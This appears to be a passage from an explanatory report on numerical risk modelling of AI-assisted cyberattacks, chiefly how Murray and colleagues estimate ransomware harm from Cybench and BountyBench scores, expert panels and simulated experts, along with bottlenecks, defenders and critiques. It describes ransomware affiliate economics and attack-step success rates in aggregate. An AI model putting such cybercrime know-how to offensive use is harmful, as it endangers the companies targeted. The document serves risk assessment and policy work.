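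They split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They assume the attacker must succeed at every step they include, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given success at the one before.

The best-documented scenario is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people, called affiliates, who rent their ransomware from a larger gang.

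| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Number of known affiliates, reduced by assumed shares |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Working time, past successes and income needs |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | – | Product of nine step probabilities |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | 30% of victims pay $550,000 on average |
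| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Survey of victims |

Multiplying the most likely values, with the loss rounded to $0.8 million, gives about $102 million a year.

The attackers have a 50% to 90% chance of succeeding at each of the nine steps. Their overall chance is only 6.4% because they have to succeed at all nine, so small improvements at each step compound. If AI raised each probability by five percentage points, the overall chance would rise to 11.7%.

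The number of groups depends on a similar chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues assume that 200 of about 700 affiliates are ten-person groups, that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten. As a check, they scale up the ransoms in this scenario to all affiliates and get $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. The check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the loss in the scenario.

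### Where human difficulty enters

The baseline uses human working time to estimate the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days, an average of 4.25 days. They round this up to five days, or one working week, so six hackers could make six attempts a week. They halve that because a small group would struggle to manage so many at once, which gives about 150 attempts a year. Estimates based on past successes and on the income a group needs give 350 and 400, and they settle on 200.

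They also use a task's difficulty for humans to interpret benchmark scores. They ranked the Cybench tasks by first solve time and chose ten as reference points. For each one, they asked what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and every easier one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model they considered, had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks in the online version of Cybench. They treated it as able to solve the 20 tasks with the shortest first solve times, the hardest of which took the fastest team 45 minutes.

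This conversion loses information. The human experts assessed only five of the ten tasks. Of those five, the hardest below the 45-minute mark had a first solve time of 11 minutes, so their estimates for current AI refer to that task, while the simulated experts had a 43-minute task. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI model that solves a 40-minute task may not solve every quicker one.

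Their other benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. It has no first solve times, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks by four methods, merged the rankings, and asked a human expert to check part of the result. For the ransomware scenario, they used BountyBench for the early steps of the attack and for the numbers of groups and attempts, and Cybench for the later steps and the losses. They admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation, but they used Cybench for that step because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the attackers could encrypt a victim's files. Cybench's first solve times therefore inform the estimate of how many companies will pay.

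### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. The process took so much time that the panel covered only the small-company ransomware scenario.

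For the full set of scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a researcher in AI security. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. On the scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

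The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because all the experts saw the same baseline values and a probability can't exceed 100%. The human answers also had flaws. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Each round uses only one expert so that a pessimist's answers stay together. If it mixed answers from different experts, high and low values would partly cancel out and the final range would be too narrow.

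### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine risk models, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Current AI increased expected harm most in the amateur phishing scenario, where the simulated experts expected it to help with personalised emails and research on victims. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

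In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce harm, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. That second effect comes from the estimation method, so these results are poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

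The table gives the simulated experts' results for small-company ransomware, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total harm per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

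The upper end of the range for October 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. The most likely total, $103 million, is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't mean that AI adds nothing. The baseline is a product of most likely values, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. Murray and colleagues therefore compare averages, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

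Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given in April 2026, so the right-hand column now applies to the factors that depend on Cybench. That column also contains the highest estimates the method can give until someone adds harder tasks and consults the experts again.

Even with an AI model that solves the hardest tasks, the simulated experts expected only 250 attempts per group, compared with 200 in the baseline. They reasoned that more attacks increase the risk of detection, need more infrastructure and still require people to check the AI's work. An evaluator who had measured a scale differential of 10 might expect ten times as many break-ins if they didn't account for these bottlenecks.

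### When a tenfold scale differential multiplies harm

Suppose 20 groups each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause a loss of $400,000 per success. That makes 50 break-ins and $20 million of harm. Now suppose the groups hand the hacking over to AI agents with a scale differential of S. This ratio already includes the success rate, so the new number of break-ins should be 50 × S. Multiplying the attempts by S and also raising the success rate would count the same gain twice.

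If nothing else limits the groups, harm is S times $20 million. The table compares this with three possible bottlenecks:

- Each break-in takes 60 hours of hacking, including failed attempts, and 40 hours of negotiating and laundering money that people still do themselves. The number of break-ins then grows by a factor of 100 / (40 + 60/S).
- The groups can cash out from at most 100 victims a year, and don't attack more than that.
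- Only 150 companies a year have a flaw that the groups can use.

| Scale differential | No bottleneck | Human work remains | Cashing-out limit | Limited targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $29 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $38 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| 10 | $200 million | $43 million | $40 million | $60 million |

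If each break-in takes 40 hours of human work, even infinitely fast agents could raise harm to only $50 million. Murray and colleagues mention earlier research that defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. A step that takes exactly 10% is a modest obstacle, because removing it would allow only 11% more attacks with the same resources.

The cashing-out limit reduces harm only if attackers break into no more companies than they can collect ransoms from. Suppose that $80,000 of each loss is ransom and $320,000 is the cost of recovery, roughly the proportions in the SaferAI scenario. If the groups broke into 500 companies but collected ransoms from only 100, the total harm would be $168 million, compared with $40 million if they had broken into only those 100.

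The SaferAI panel discussed which limits are real. One expert said that LockBit, once the largest ransomware gang, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, so hacking skill alone was not enough to join. Others noted that gangs already set ransoms according to what a company can afford, so AI may not raise them much. A shortage of targets is less likely to limit attacks on small companies, since there are tens of millions of them and about 10% of devices may lack a security update four months after its release. Human work and cashing out are more likely to limit these attacks.

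### A tenfold error in the human baseline

The scale differential is proportional to the human time, so an error in the human time changes the scale differential by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator reports a scale differential of 10 because they believe a task takes a specialist ten hours, when it actually takes one. The true scale differential is 1, and the true harm is $20 million. The harm estimate is ten times too high if there is no bottleneck, but only two to three times too high with any of the three bottlenecks.

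If the evaluator made the opposite mistake, the true scale differential would be 100. Without a bottleneck, harm would be $2 billion instead of the estimated $200 million. With 40 hours of human work per break-in, it would be $49 million instead of $43 million. Under the other two limits, the estimate would be exactly right. A rough human baseline is therefore good enough when a bottleneck clearly applies even at the lowest plausible scale differential. The baseline's accuracy matters most when nobody knows whether the true scale differential is high enough to reach the limit.

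In SaferAI's risk models, a uniform error in first solve times would not change which task a given score corresponds to. If every time were ten times too long, the Cybench tasks would stay in the same order. The time for MOTP may be too short by a factor of five, but correcting it would not change the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. MOTP ranks 22nd, so moving it further down the list would leave the first 20 tasks unchanged.

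The error could still have influenced the experts. In the workshop, some argued that the harder Cybench tasks would take a person hours, and that an AI model able to do hours of human work would help a great deal with moving through a network. That argument is weaker if the tasks really take minutes. Nobody measured how much weight each expert gave the argument, so the error's effect on the final estimate is unknown.

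An error in the assumed working time per attack has a more direct effect. If an attack took half a person-day instead of five, the limit based on labour would be 1,500 attempts a year instead of 150. The modellers would notice such a large error because their other two methods gave 350 and 400. Several independent estimates of the same factor protect against a bad human baseline better than any later adjustment.

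### Novices, experts and defenders

In the calculation, help for novices mainly increases the number of attackers. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need ready-made code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws, whereas an agent can now write it on request. The SaferAI panel disagreed about barriers other than technical skill. Some experts thought newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang, especially where law enforcement is weak. Others doubted this, because victims find a threat more credible when it comes from a gang they have heard of.

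Better tools for experts could still add more harm, because a few groups probably carry out most attacks. According to the panel, eight brokers account for 80% of the offers of access to hacked networks, and affiliates are likely to be similarly concentrated. If a fifth of the groups make four fifths of the attacks, doubling the leading groups' output would raise the total by 80%, while doubling the weaker groups' output would raise it by 20%. The weaker groups' output would have to rise fivefold to add as much. SaferAI's nine risk models show no consistent advantage for either more or less skilled attackers, but this is weak evidence because it comes from simulated experts.

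Defenders can use the same AI models, but Murray and colleagues leave out the defenders' response because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests of attack alone miss how AI helps defenders. In the invented example with no bottleneck, defenders facing a scale differential of 10 would have to cut the attackers' success rate by 90% to keep harm at $20 million.

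The best defence depends on what limits the attackers. If they have the capacity for 500 break-ins but only 150 companies have a usable flaw, halving their success rate doesn't reduce the harm, because they can still break into all 150. Fixing the flaw at half of those companies would halve the harm.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by three experts, predicts that attackers will benefit first. AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws and write exploits, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install updates without breaking anything. The report says defenders could gain the advantage in the longer term, because AI could monitor and repair systems continuously and defenders can see far more of their own networks than an attacker can.

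The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that neither attackers nor defenders are bound to win, and that the net advantage varies from tool to tool and can be measured and influenced by governments (CNAS, 2025). An average across all defenders could also be misleading. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls for free tools, money and expertise for small businesses, open-source projects and utilities. Without such help, the small companies in SaferAI's ransomware scenario may get little benefit from AI that protects large ones well.

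### What official assessments say the measurements support

The National Academies' consultation, published in June 2026, concludes that AI's hacking abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It found no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how this changes. This limits how precisely policymakers can match their response to the risk. The consultation nevertheless expresses confidence about the direction of change and the need for better security throughout society. Its conclusions are expert judgement, since its terms of reference exclude formal findings and recommendations.

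That position sets a lower standard of evidence than SaferAI's aims require. A government that knows only that attackers are improving can conclude that organisations should install security updates faster. SaferAI wants to justify claims such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain benchmark score will lead to more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. No assessment by the National Academies endorses a figure of that kind. Demand for such estimates may grow anyway, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic risk modelling.

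### The case against numerical estimates

The modellers' own list of limitations supports much of the critics' case. No data connect benchmark scores to changes in real attacks, so the estimated effect of AI rests entirely on judgement. The data on attacks without AI are also poor. One source counts 493 million ransomware attempts in a year. That would be about 160,000 for each person in the ransomware trade, so the source presumably counts every email or scan as an attempt. Rare disasters may also account for much of the expected harm, and experts find those hardest to estimate.

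Researchers who assign probabilities to arguments that an AI system is safe raise another objection. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every part of the argument, and simple methods of combining the parts often wrongly treat them as independent. Murray and colleagues accept that the first problem partly applies to their method, but respond that experts' ranges and simulation still allow confident statements about the total, for example that harm will probably exceed some amount. This only partly answers the objection, because simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the result but can't correct a mistake they all share, such as overestimating how much puzzle-solving helps a criminal.

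The best argument for numerical risk modelling is that the alternatives are limited. A controlled trial can't test how AI would help a state's top hackers, or what a future AI model might do. A verbal forecast that risk will increase "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, and it doesn't show exactly where two experts disagree, as a number would. Murray and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power, where numerical methods took decades to mature. But those industries could learn from recorded failures, whereas victims of hacking often conceal attacks and criminals rarely report their failures.

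The modellers also say that their estimates can be checked against actual losses, since a predicted tenfold rise would show up in the statistics. It would, but many of the predicted changes are smaller. The most likely harm in the small-company scenario roughly doubles between the AI of October 2025 and an AI that solves the hardest tasks. In the survey used for the recovery costs, the average cost across companies of all sizes fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2025, so ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide a doubling.
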